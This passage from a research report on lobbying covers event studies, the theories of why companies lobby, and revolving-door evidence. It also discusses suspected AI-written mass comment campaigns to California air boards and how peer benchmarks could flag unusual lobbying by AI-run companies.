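| Election of 2016 | Advocates of the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 1.68% loss | $168 million |
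| Ethics law of 2007 | Companies that lobbied | 0.7% to 1.4% loss, before adjustments | $70 million to $140 million |
| Sudden death of a member of Congress | Campaign donors | 0.60% loss | $60 million |
| News about Cheney | Companies with board ties to him | About zero | About zero |

Event studies can detect valuable connections and major policy changes, but like the studies of market value, they would miss most of the ordinary gains from lobbying. For example, a one-time gain of $5 million would raise the value of a $10 billion company by only 0.05%.

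### Why a price change does not prove a favor

An event study measures what investors believe, and investors can be wrong. They may also expect a connected company to do well without special treatment. Acemoglu and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the Geithner result is that officials in a crisis call and hire people they know. They found no reason to suspect corruption. Access to Treasury officials still gives an executive an advantage, even if nobody asks for a favor.

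Selection bias is also a problem. In a study by Brian Knight that Milyo reviews, shares in companies that analysts expected to benefit from a Bush presidency rose 3% over the 2000 election, while shares in those that analysts linked to Al Gore fell 6%. Share prices moved more for companies that had donated more. If the donations had caused those movements, they would have earned a return of about 2,000%. Milyo argues that the companies more likely donated because the election mattered so much to them.

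### Higher returns can be pay for risk

A sudden rise in a share's price on good news means something different from a high return over many years. Suppose investors expect a share to be worth $110 in a year. If they want an 8% return, they will pay about $102 today. If the company seems riskier and they want 10%, they will pay only $100. The riskier share then earns a higher return because investors paid less for it.

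The higher returns in *Corporate climate lobbying* seem to compensate investors for risk. From 2010 to 2022, a one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying against climate policy was associated with returns 4.33% a year higher. Unexpected lobbying success does not seem to explain this, since the companies that lobbied more did not beat earnings expectations more often. The main risks were probably new climate laws and damage to a company's reputation.

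The same companies' shares rose in April 2010, when a leading Republican senator withdrew support for a climate bill, and fell in July 2022, when Democrats announced the Inflation Reduction Act. Both movements fit the risk explanation, but they would also occur if investors simply expected climate laws to cost these companies money. The higher returns appeared only in the second half of the period studied, so chance is harder to rule out. The study also classified a company's lobbying as against climate policy if its executives or lobbyists donated mainly to Republicans, so it is uncertain which side each company was on.

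Exposure to regulation could explain both the lobbying and the risk. This would fit the option-price study by Buzard and colleagues, in which companies that lobbied faced less election risk than otherwise similar companies. Whether or not it does, an observer should not treat several years of high share returns as profits from lobbying.

### Companies with no share price

An AI-run company would probably not have publicly traded shares. Delaware's draft bill would give each such company a single owner, which would make the usual event study impossible. Unlisted companies are already missing from this research. The study of the 2007 ethics law began with about 750 companies that had lobbied but excluded nearly 200 for lack of share-price data, probably because many were not on a major exchange.

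If the owner were a listed company, an observer could watch its share price instead, but the effect would usually be too small to detect. If the AI-run company made up 2% of the owner's value, a political success that raised the AI-run company's value by 10% would raise the owner's by only 0.2%.

The share prices of listed competitors might be more informative. If a state exempted one large AI-run company from a costly rule and its competitors' shares fell, that would suggest investors thought the exemption gave it a real advantage. If the exemption covered the whole industry, the competitors' shares should rise, and the size of the rise would help an observer estimate the decision's value to the private company. Neither reaction would show that the company influenced the decision, and a business as small as Andon Market would not affect any competitor's share price.

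The records of connections may be more useful here than the share prices. Acemoglu and colleagues could count Citigroup's 34 meetings with Geithner because *The New York Times* had published his calendar. An observer could count an AI-run company's meetings with its regulators in the same way if the officials' calendars were public and recorded contacts with AI systems. The AI manager would have no old friends in government or seats on charity boards, but the company's owner might have both.

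## Does lobbying money buy influence or supply information?

Investors thought ties to Timothy Geithner were worth money, but share prices cannot show what those ties provided. An official might do favors for people he knows, or he might trust what they tell him. Lobbying raises the same question. The contest models behind some estimates of returns do not answer it, because they do not explain how lobbying changes a bill's chances.

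The main explanations for corporate lobbying are that companies pay for policies, supply information that officials lack, or do work for legislators who already agree with them. Studies of lobbyists' careers show that clients pay more for connections than for expertise. But connections may be valuable partly because officials believe information from people they know.

### Trading money for policy

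Grossman and Helpman (2000), in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, explain a model of tariffs that they first published in 1994. Each organized industry tells the government how much it would contribute for each possible set of tariffs. The government then chooses the tariffs that maximize

contributions + a × public welfare

Here a is the number of dollars in contributions that would make up for one dollar of harm to the public. For an organized industry in a small country, the resulting tariff t is given by

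t ÷ (1 + t) = [(1 − α) ÷ (a + α)] × [(output ÷ imports) ÷ e]

where α is the share of the population that belongs to an organized group, and e measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises. Suppose α is 80%, e is 1 and the industry's output is five times the country's imports of the same product. If the government values a dollar of contributions as much as a dollar of public welfare, the tariff is 125%. If it values public welfare 50 times as much, the tariff is about 2%.

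The public loses from these tariffs, although competing groups limit the damage. If everyone belonged to an organized group (α = 1), the tariff would be zero. In related work, Grossman and Helpman found that free trade agreements are easiest to pass when they do the most harm. An agreement that shifts imports from a cheap outside supplier to a more expensive partner country pleases the partner's exporters and does little to upset local producers.

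*Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation* (Goldberg and Maggi, 1997) found that American trade barriers in 1983 fit the model's basic predictions. But it also estimated that the government valued public welfare 50 to 88 times as much as contributions. At that ratio, even if the sugar subsidy did only $1 million of net harm to the country, winning it would have cost the industry at least $50 million, not the $192,000 it gave in 1985. *Is Protection Really for Sale?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2008), a survey of this research, concludes that the model needs more convincing tests.

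### Spending money to be believed

The second theory starts from the fact that companies often know more than officials about how a policy would work. But companies also have reasons to exaggerate, so officials need a way to decide when to believe them. In *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment*, Potters and van Winden (2000) tested their 1992 model, in which the cost of lobbying helps officials make that decision.

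Suppose a company wants an official to relax a rule. Only the company knows whether relaxing it would be a good idea, and the official puts the chance at one in three. The payoffs below, in Dutch guilders, come from the experiment, which used colored disks instead of rules.

| Would relaxing the rule be a good idea? | Official keeps the rule | Official relaxes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No (two chances in three) | Company 2, official 3 | Company 4, official 1 |
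| Yes (one chance in three) | Company 1, official 0 | Company 7, official 1 |

Lobbying costs the company half a guilder. A company with a good case gains 6 guilders if it persuades the official, so it always lobbies. A company with a bad case gains only 2, and in equilibrium it lobbies a quarter of the time. When the official hears from a lobbyist, the chance that the case is good is therefore

(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4) = 2/3

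At those odds the official expects 1 guilder from either choice, and relaxes the rule a quarter of the time. In a second version of the game, lobbying costs 1.5 guilders and the official relaxes the rule three-quarters of the time. The official responds more to expensive lobbying because a company with a bad case has less reason to pay for it. The lobbyist's words make no difference, since lying costs the same as telling the truth.

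If the official's payoff stands for the public interest, the public gains nothing from lobbying here. Without lobbying, the official would always keep the rule and average 2 guilders. With lobbying, the average is still 2, because the losses from mistakes cancel out the gains from good decisions. If lobbying cost 3 guilders in the first version, only companies with a good case would do it, and the official's average would rise to 2.33, as it would if lobbyists were honest.

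Potters and van Winden had students and 30 professional lobbyists and public affairs officials play the game for money. The professionals followed the predictions more closely, revealed more of what they knew and earned more than the students. Their profession's rules, such as never misinforming an official, may partly explain this. *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)* (Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet, 2014) identifies a possible equilibrium that the original analysis missed, for cases in which the official already leans toward the company's position.

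Whether voters gain from lobbying also depends on what the politician would have done without it. In the model in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen 1993), voters benefit if the politician would otherwise have decided in ignorance, but not if the politician would have investigated anyway. The information lobbyists supply can also be one-sided. *Endogenous Informational Lobbying* (Austen-Smith 1997) assumes that money buys only a chance to speak to a legislator and that only information can change the legislator's mind. Policy can still be biased, because some people are more willing to pay for access and those who get it choose which arguments to make.

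### Helping legislators who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with allied legislators, although both theories suggest that they should concentrate on legislators whose minds they might change. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that this makes sense if lobbying gives legislators labor and expertise.

"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" assumes that legislators have to work to influence policy, that their time and staff are limited, and that they care about several issues, some more than others. It also assumes that lobbyists specialize in a few issues, so they can do some of that work more efficiently. Lobbyists write speeches and amendments, analyze bills, and count how many of a legislator's colleagues are likely to vote yes.

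Suppose a lobbyist writes a speech that saves a legislator's office 10 hours. If the office spends 10% of its time on the lobbyist's issue and divides the saved time the same way, the issue gets one extra hour. An office that spends 60% of its time on the issue would give it six. Lobbyists therefore have the most reason to help their strongest allies, especially committee chairs and others who can get more done with the same effort.

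Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works more like a matching grant, because the legislator's staff have to put in time to use the help. An aide might drop other work to develop a lobbyist's amendment, so the lobbyist's issue gets more attention and another issue gets less.

The theory also explains why legislators meet with research groups that have no money to donate, and why they often call lobbyists themselves. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) quotes a newspaper report of a case that fits the theory. During the 2009 health care debate, lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech wrote all or part of the statements of more than a dozen House members.

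Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind when the legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. They are more skeptical that donations buy votes. One careful study they cite found that farm groups gave about $180 more per vote during the debate on the 1985 farm bill, which would be a very low price for a vote.

| Theory | Whom companies should lobby | What high spending suggests | When the public can gain |
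|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Officials who can deliver the policy | The policy is valuable to the company | Rarely, though competing groups can limit the harm |
| Information | Officials who are unsure | The company has a lot at stake and perhaps a good case | When lobbying tells officials something true that they would not have learned |
| Subsidy | Strong, effective allies | The company is paying for a lot of legislative work | When the extra work serves constituents and does not crowd out other issues |

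Under the subsidy theory, a legislator who accepts help on a cause she already supports has done nothing wrong, but companies can afford to give more help than most other groups. Hall and Deardorff write that representation can be "compromised without individual representatives being compromised". *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (Ellis and Groll, 2018) combines this theory with the information theory. In its model, policymakers can also deliberately induce lobbyists to pay for some of the work.

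### When a lobbyist's senator leaves office

Former congressional staff often become well-paid lobbyists. They may earn more because they know their old boss or because they know how Congress works, and their income alone doesn't show which. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) looked at what happened when the boss left office, which removed most of the connection's value while the lobbyist's knowledge of policy stayed the same.

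Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and larger for more senior senators. *The Power of K Street*, which describes an earlier version of the research, put the average loss at about $177,000 a year and found that it lasted at least three years.

Lobbyists' revenue drops suddenly when the senator they worked for leaves, which is strong evidence that clients pay for connections. If it fell only because less able staff work for politicians whose careers are already declining, the fall should be gradual. The size of the drop also implies that lobbyists keep about three-quarters of their revenue without the connection, although some of that could come from other people they know.

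### Lobbyists who follow politicians

Bertrand and colleagues studied about 37,000 people who lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had personally donated to the politician's campaign. Most of these donations were small, with a median of $500, and they treat them as signs of existing relationships. The measure misses many ties, since of 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, only 39% had donated to those relatives.

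The economists then looked at politicians who moved to new committees and found that lobbyists connected to them tended to follow them to their new issues. If lobbyists mainly sold expertise, a health care specialist should keep working on health care when a friend in Congress moves from a health committee to a defense one. The overlap between a lobbyist's issues and a politician's new issues was 17% to 77% higher, depending on the method, if the two were already connected. Lobbyists did not follow politicians from the opposite party, and specialists followed less than others.

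Clients also paid more for connections. When an outside lobbying firm assigned someone connected to a politician who worked on the client's issue, it charged the client 8% to 10% more. A specialist on the issue added only 3% to 5%. On an average client bill of $63,200, a relevant connection added about $5,000 to $6,300, and a lobbyist usually worked on dozens of client bills a year.

Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much each lobbyist added to client fees. Specialists earned no premium, while lobbyists connected to at least five politicians brought in 6% to 10% more. The value of connections depended on timing, with Republican lobbyists earning up to 30% more than Democratic ones when Republicans controlled the government. Specialists in an issue did not earn more when spending on it boomed, because other lobbyists began working on it too. Expertise on most issues therefore seems fairly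 easy to find.

### The best case for information

A high price for connections does not show that information is unimportant, because prices depend on scarcity. A company can often get expertise from its own engineers or a university, but it is harder to find someone a particular legislator trusts. John Boehner, who later became Speaker of the House, said in 2006 that many lobbyists were strangers to legislators. Without long relationships, he said, "there is no way for us to tell the difference" between the honest ones and the rest.

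On this view, a connection makes a lobbyist's claims more credible, as a costly message does in Potters and van Winden's model. A lobbyist who misleads an old boss could lose a relationship worth well over $100,000 a year, so the old boss has some reason to believe the lobbyist. Part of the revenue lost when a senator leaves would then be the value of that trust. In a 1989 survey cited by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, lobbyists ranked knowledge of policy and of how government works above personal connections, though they have an obvious reason to say so.

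Bertrand and colleagues found more direct evidence. In theory, a politician can learn more from two biased experts if their biases point in opposite directions, because each can expose the other's exaggerations. So if politicians want information, lobbyists from the opposite party should make up a larger share of their specialist contacts than of their nonspecialist ones. The study found that they made up about 26% of specialist contacts and about 17% of nonspecialist contacts.

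Bertrand and colleagues argue that a simple trade of favors would not produce this pattern. But such a trade might produce it if specialists, who work on few issues, need access to every important member of a committee regardless of party. Only 7.6% of the lobbyists connected to a typical politician were specialists from the opposite party, while 59.1% were nonspecialists from the politician's own party. The pattern is good evidence that some lobbyists supply information, but it does not show that most do.

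Even accurate information can serve a harmful purpose. *The Power of K Street* describes research by three International Monetary Fund economists, who found that mortgage lenders that lobbied more made riskier loans before the 2008 crisis. In areas where those lenders were active, more borrowers later fell behind on their payments. This could mean that lenders lobbied for weak rules or hoped for a rescue, but lenders in risky markets may simply have had more reason to lobby. Simon and Goldschmidt (2023) reject the idea that information from lobbyists always helps society while contributions always harm it. How much lobbying distorts policy remains an open question, according to Bombardini and Trebbi's review of the evidence, *Empirical Models of Lobbying*.

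### Former officials as lobbyists today

Hiring former officials is now common. In 2025, 866 members of Congress and congressional staff became lobbyists, according to LegiStorm (2026), a company that tracks people who work in Congress. That was 60% more than in 2024 and above the previous record of 777, set in 2007. These moves usually increase in the year after a presidential election, so part of the rise was predictable.

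By law, former representatives must wait one year before lobbying Congress, and former senators must wait two (Public Citizen, 2019). But they can immediately lobby federal agencies or join a lobbying firm as "strategic consultants" who advise others on how to approach their old colleagues.

Former congressional officials who join lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists seem to be worth a lot to those firms. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) finds that the firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20% when these officials joined, mostly because the firms gained clients. A typical registered lobbyist brings in about as much, so the increase is surprising if the former officials really spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying. Some may be lobbying more than that without registering, but well-known former officials could also attract clients without doing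 much work.

### What to look at besides total spending

Suppose two companies each spend $1 million on lobbying. One pays engineers to explain a safety rule to an agency, and the other hires the former chief of staff of the senator who oversees the agency. Spending totals don't distinguish the two, so an observer has to look at whom each company lobbied, what it supplied and whom it hired.

Lobbyists ordinarily meet often with allied legislators and contact undecided ones before a close vote. A legislator who reverses a long-held position soon after a company's lobbyist visits with a donation deserves more attention, although new information or pressure from voters could also explain the change. US lobbying filings do not name the legislators contacted, so an observer would need officials' calendars to check whether they met.

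Written material is easier to check. Other experts can test the claims in a company's public comments, and an observer can compare the company's drafts with the text of bills and speeches. Matching passages would show that the company helped write the bill or speech, as Genentech's lobbyists did, but not that it paid for the legislator's support.

Lobbyists' names may be the most useful clue in the US register, because registrations list their recent senior government jobs. If a company hires a lobbyist just after the lobbyist's former boss joins an important committee, and drops the lobbyist when the boss retires, it was probably paying for access. If it keeps the same specialists while the committee's members change, it was more likely paying for expertise. Lobbyists' donation reports can reveal other ties, though many connected lobbyists never donate.

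An AI-run company would have to get most of its personal connections by hiring people, as many human-run companies do. An observer would learn less from one such hire than from whether the company's hiring followed changes in who regulated it, and whether similar companies hired the same way.

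## Why dollar figures mislead when AI makes advocacy cheap

Spending is a good measure of lobbying only if more lobbying costs more money. AI weakens that link because software can write and send thousands of letters for very little money. A recent email campaign in California shows how much advocacy can happen without any public spending figure, although the company behind the emails denies that AI was used.

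### 20,000 emails to an air-quality board

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted 7–5 against two rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Agenda items usually attract fewer than ten comments, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a *Los Angeles Times* investigation.

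Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign or how much it cost, so there is no public proof that the gas company funded it.

The emails made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the district itself had written. Others were supposedly from different people but had the same address, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent an email and three knew nothing about it. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, later found four more people who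 denied writing emails, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a reprint of a Fast Company article.

Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the emails were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of unauthorized emails could be from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, since people may be more likely to reply if they didn't write the email sent in their name. The district said it could not reach a firm conclusion about the whole batch. It also did not establish that AI wrote the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

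CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, although he says it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. The company also denies sending emails without people's consent. Clevinger had earlier told a trade magazine that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, a response rate of about 4% would have produced 20,000 emails, so the volume alone does not show fraud.

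Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate an alleged AI astroturf campaign, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and in June Planning Magazine still reported only calls for one.

It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. Many board members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes, according to an observer's account in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments*. The rules would have passed if two members had switched sides. But the board had other reasons to hesitate. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court.

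### What a payment in the Bay Area does not show

A similar case near San Francisco did leave a spending record, but it explains little. At least 85 letters opposing a plan to phase out gas water heaters came from a software company working for the Bay Area Council, a business group. In spring 2026, the local air district's staff recommended delaying the plan by a year. In *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, Green (2026) found lobbying disclosures showing that Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

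The disclosures do not show what the money was for, and the Council did not answer Green's questions about it. It would be meaningless to divide the payment by the number of letters, which gives about $1,800 per letter, because the money may have supported different work. By March, before the quarter of Chevron's payment began, ten people had already told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had not written letters sent in their names, so the payment came after those letters.

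### How much advocacy AI writes

Little data exists on how much lobbying text AI writes. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that a detection program flagged very few comments as AI-written in two Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceedings. One proceeding had only 61 comments, so the test is weak evidence about mass campaigns. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that campaigns on energy projects and green regulations often used automation and AI, but the excerpt in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) gives no percentage.

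The closest figures for companies come from other kinds of writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated that AI had written or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024, and about 18% of that in consumers' financial complaints. Much better models have appeared since, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

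The method is still useful because it estimates the share of AI-assisted text in a large collection without identifying which documents AI wrote, so researchers could apply it to thousands of public comments. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) used AI detection on government documents, but nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for lobbying submissions.

The growing number of comments is not good evidence of AI use either. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) found that agencies published an average of 279,000 comments a year on the federal website Regulations.gov in 2008–2015, and 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. Most of the second period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People could also fake comments in bulk without modern AI. The FCC received more than 20 million comments on its net neutrality proposals, largely because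 of a bot farm.

*DOCKET* (2026), a study of 42.3 million comments on federal rules, compared language models' suggestions for changing proposed rules with those of real commenters. The models mostly repeated points made by government bodies and industry. They rarely raised points made by unions, advocates or individuals, even when told to write as one. If many people used these models to write comments, industry's arguments could become more common without any company paying for it.

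*DOCKET* also found that when agencies rewrote part of a rule, they adopted wording from comments 11% to 26% of the time. A well-written comment can therefore affect a rule without a meeting or a connected lobbyist, and AI makes such comments cheaper to draft.

### Why spending can fall as lobbying grows

The model in *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) helps explain why cheaper lobbying does not always mean more spending. In the model, an agency proposes a rule, and the affected industry then decides how hard to lobby against it. This lobbying can include technical analyses, testimony, pressure on officials and lawsuits.

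Let g be the gap between the proposed rule and the one the industry wants. Each unit of effort, e, closes the gap by one unit. The industry chooses the effort that minimizes

(g − e)² + αe²

The first part is the harm from whatever gap remains. The second is the cost of lobbying, and α measures how expensive effort is. The best choice is

e = g ÷ (1 + α)

and the industry therefore spends

αg² ÷ (1 + α)²

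Groll and O'Halloran give no numerical example. The figures below are a new calculation from their formula, with g set to 1.

| Cost of effort (α) | Effort | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When α falls from 4 to 1, lobbying becomes cheaper and the industry buys so much more of it that spending rises. When α falls further to 0.25, effort rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but spending drops from 0.25 to 0.16. By then the industry has closed most of the gap and has little left to buy, so lower costs mainly save it money.

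The first and third rows have the same spending, but the industry lobbies four times as hard in the third. An observer with only the spending figures would see no difference between them.

The turning point of α = 1 comes from the squared terms in the model, and nobody has measured α for real companies, so we can't predict whether AI will raise or lower a particular company's spending. But the model shows that a flat or falling budget is poor evidence that a company is lobbying less, even if the budget drops below the federal disclosure threshold.

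### How a company can win without lobbying

In the calculation above, the agency's proposal stays the same however cheap lobbying becomes. In the full model, the agency expects the industry to lobby and chooses its proposal accordingly. Lobbying also imposes a burden on the agency, which Groll and O'Halloran call β, for each unit of effort. In practice, this burden might include the work of answering comments and defending the rule in court. If the agency is free to choose any rule and wants one of strength s, the final rule has a strength of

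s − β ÷ 2α

until it reaches zero, the point at which the industry faces no regulation. The next table is also a new calculation, with s = 1 and β = 0.4.

| Cost of effort (α) | Strength of final rule | Lobbying effort | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule gets weaker in every row, while spending rises slightly and then falls to zero. In the second row, the agency proposes a rule of strength 1.8 because it expects the industry to weaken it. In the last row, the agency would lose more by resisting than it would gain from the rule, so it gives the industry what it wants from the start, and the industry no longer needs to lobby. Groll and O'Halloran suggest that this could define agency capture, in which the threat of lobbying alone is enough.

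AI could push an agency toward this point in two ways. It makes effort cheaper for companies, which lowers α. It can also greatly increase the number of detailed objections that agency staff have to read and answer, which raises β. But agencies may use AI to process the objections, which would lower β again.

Groll and O'Halloran present this theoretical prediction as a hypothesis for others to test. Testing it with lobbying records would be difficult, because a company that gets its way without lobbying looks the same in those records as one that has no interest in the rule.

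Comparing proposed rules with final ones would help only partly. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* compares the individual commands in rules, such as what a company must or must not do, instead of whole documents. This can show where a rule became weaker after the agency proposed it, but it would miss concessions the agency made before publishing anything. Finding those would require early drafts, or a comparison with a similar agency elsewhere that faced the same problem without the same companies.

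### Access and trust are still scarce

Spending may well remain informative, because AI can write more letters but cannot give senators more time. Clients pay more for lobbyists with connections than for those with expertise, and connections could become even more valuable if written arguments cost almost nothing to produce. The leading AI companies have excellent writing tools, yet their reported lobbying spending has grown quickly.

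That growth is consistent with the model. In the first calculation, spending rises with the square of g, so a company with twice as much at stake would spend four times as much even if the cost of effort stayed the same. Higher stakes could therefore explain why AI companies are spending more. Their spending might have grown even faster without AI, but there is no way to check.

Messages should also become less persuasive as they get cheaper. In the first version of Potters and van Winden's lobbying game, cutting the cost of lobbying from 0.5 guilders to 0.05 would reduce the official's chance of relaxing the rule from 25% to 2.5%, because lobbying would no longer show that a company had a good case.

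This protection works only if officials know that a message took little effort to produce. The emails in Southern California appeared to come from individual constituents, and officials have long taken such emails as a sign that somebody cared enough to write. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public engagement depends on some effort, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero. Once officials learn to discount these emails, they may also discount emails that constituents wrote themselves.

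Spending will therefore probably remain a reasonable guide to how much access a company buys, but become a worse guide to how much it writes. An AI-run company might lobby mostly in writing, at least at first, because it would start with few personal connections.

### What to count instead

Counting comments is the obvious alternative to counting dollars. Marcum and Paine have built a public dashboard from nearly 20 million comments posted on Regulations.gov. But 129 federal agencies do not take part in the site, and some important ones, including the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, run their own systems.

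Even official counts can be wrong. Until recently, anyone who uploaded a file to Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, and the site added that number to the comment total. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) describes a test on a notice with 310 comments. One uploaded file, said to represent 999,999 people or organizations, pushed the total past a million by the next day.

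A reader replied that an audit of large bulk submissions from 2005 to 2020 found no inflated numbers from established organizations, which have reputations to protect. A new AI-run company would have much less to lose, although its owner might also have a reputation to protect.

Large organized campaigns are normal in federal rulemaking. Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* shows that most public comments on US federal rules come from organized campaigns. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* reports that 1,244 campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency averaged 10,487 submissions each, with a median of 408. The 20,000 emails in Southern California were about twice that average, but thousands of times what the local board usually received.

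Speed can also draw attention to a campaign. In July 2026, the share of comments supporting a proposed federal gun rule rose from 5.1% to 54% within 72 hours, according to The Advocate. One commenter complained that most of the new comments were identical except for the names. But a group could cause the same sudden increase by sending its members a newsletter, so speed alone does not show that anyone faked the comments.

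Researchers can find form letters by looking for repeated text. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* reports that form letters from 210 campaigns made up about 16% of the roughly 51,000 comments studied on a 2026 federal grants rule. Form letters will become harder to find as more campaigns use AI to word each one differently. A low share of form letters could then mean either that the public is writing independently or that one campaign is using software to vary its letters.

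| Measure | Who collects it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with officials | EU institutions publish many meetings; the US federal lobbying register does not | Emails and unscheduled calls usually leave no public record |
| Comments filed | Regulations.gov and separate agency systems | One person can submit many comments under different names |
| Issues covered | US lobbying reports list bills; *DOCKET* links comments to parts of rules | A long list does not show how much work went into each issue |
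| Speed of filing | Nobody routinely, though researchers can use comment dates | Deadlines and public appeals also cause sudden increases |
| Verified senders | A few agencies check samples | Few people reply, and stricter checks may discourage real ones |
| Share of text written by AI | Researchers, in occasional studies | Detectors make mistakes, and using AI is usually legal |

Verified senders would be the most useful addition, because one person could not pass as a thousand, however well the messages were written. O'Reilly points out that federal agencies do not have to check commenters' identities. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required proof that a human sent each electronic comment. A new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), aims to help agencies manage computer-generated comments without discouraging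 mass campaigns. The Southern California district is also considering human verification.

Planning Magazine quotes experts who worry that demands for personal data will put people off, and who suggest lighter checks, such as asking for a ZIP code. But a ZIP code is easy to fake, so asking for one would do little to stop a determined campaign.

California has gone further with a law, signed on September 30, 2026, that prohibits people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The law covers only deception that uses AI, so it would not have applied to CiviClick's campaign if the company's denial is true. Two civil liberties groups opposed an earlier draft because they thought it would create barriers to participation and do little about fraud, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB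 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026).

The law also excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may comment at public meetings or on proposed rules. Companies still count as persons, so it is unclear how an agency should treat a comment from a company in which AI makes all the decisions. Individuals may use AI to help them take part if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law gives no number for ordinary participation and no similar test for companies, so agencies will have to decide how much is normal.

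## How to build a benchmark from comparable firms

An observer can estimate a normal level of lobbying spending for a company from the records of similar companies:

1. Choose companies of similar size, in similar industries and with similar exposure to regulation.
2. Estimate how likely such a company is to lobby at all.
3. For companies that lobby, predict the logarithm of spending from size, industry and year.
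4. Make a second prediction that also uses the company's own past spending and the government decisions it faces.
5. Measure how far actual spending is from each prediction, relative to how far companies usually stray from theirs.
6. Flag the company if that distance exceeds a cutoff chosen in advance.

Nobody seems to have published a lobbying benchmark that does all of this. The parts come from research on lobbying and from fraud detection, which banks and phone companies use to decide which accounts to check. Bolton and Hand explain in *Statistical Fraud Detection* (2002) that most fraud detection tools compare observed data with expected values, which can come from an account's own past or from similar accounts. The same steps would work for comments or meetings if someone counted them.

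### Choosing the peers

The observer should start by separating companies from other kinds of organizations. *David and Goliath* found that lobbying budgets in its EU data differed significantly between types of organization, and that companies and business associations formed their own group.

Sales and assets are better measures of size here than the number of employees, because an AI-run company may have large sales and very few staff. Comparing by headcount would match it with small businesses that almost never lobby. Matching on other traits also helps, since *Determinants and Effects of Corporate Lobbying* found more lobbying among companies with more investment opportunities or in more concentrated industries, and less among those with more debt or cash flow.

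Industry is only a rough guide to how much regulation affects a company. Buzard and colleagues cite research in which most of the variation in political risk was between individual companies, not between industries. Their own data include each company's government contracts, a measure of its political uncertainty, and whether it employs former regulators. An observer could choose peers with similar contracts and political uncertainty, but should not match companies on whether they employ former regulators. Hiring former regulators is itself a way to gain influence, so matching on it would hide some of the unusual political activity the benchmark is meant to detect.

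Even a very close match can be uninformative by itself. Hasbro lobbied before the 2020 election and Mattel did not, so we can't infer what is normal for a toy maker from either company alone.

Fraud detection can use much larger peer groups. In *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007) compared each credit card account with the 100 active accounts that had behaved most like it in the past. They first sorted accounts by number of transactions, because activity on quiet accounts rarely rises and falls with activity on busy ones. An observer could similarly choose a company's peers partly by their past lobbying, using only years before the one under examination. If that year were included, a company that suddenly lobbied heavily would be grouped with other heavy spenders and look ordinary.

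### Whether a company lobbies, and how much

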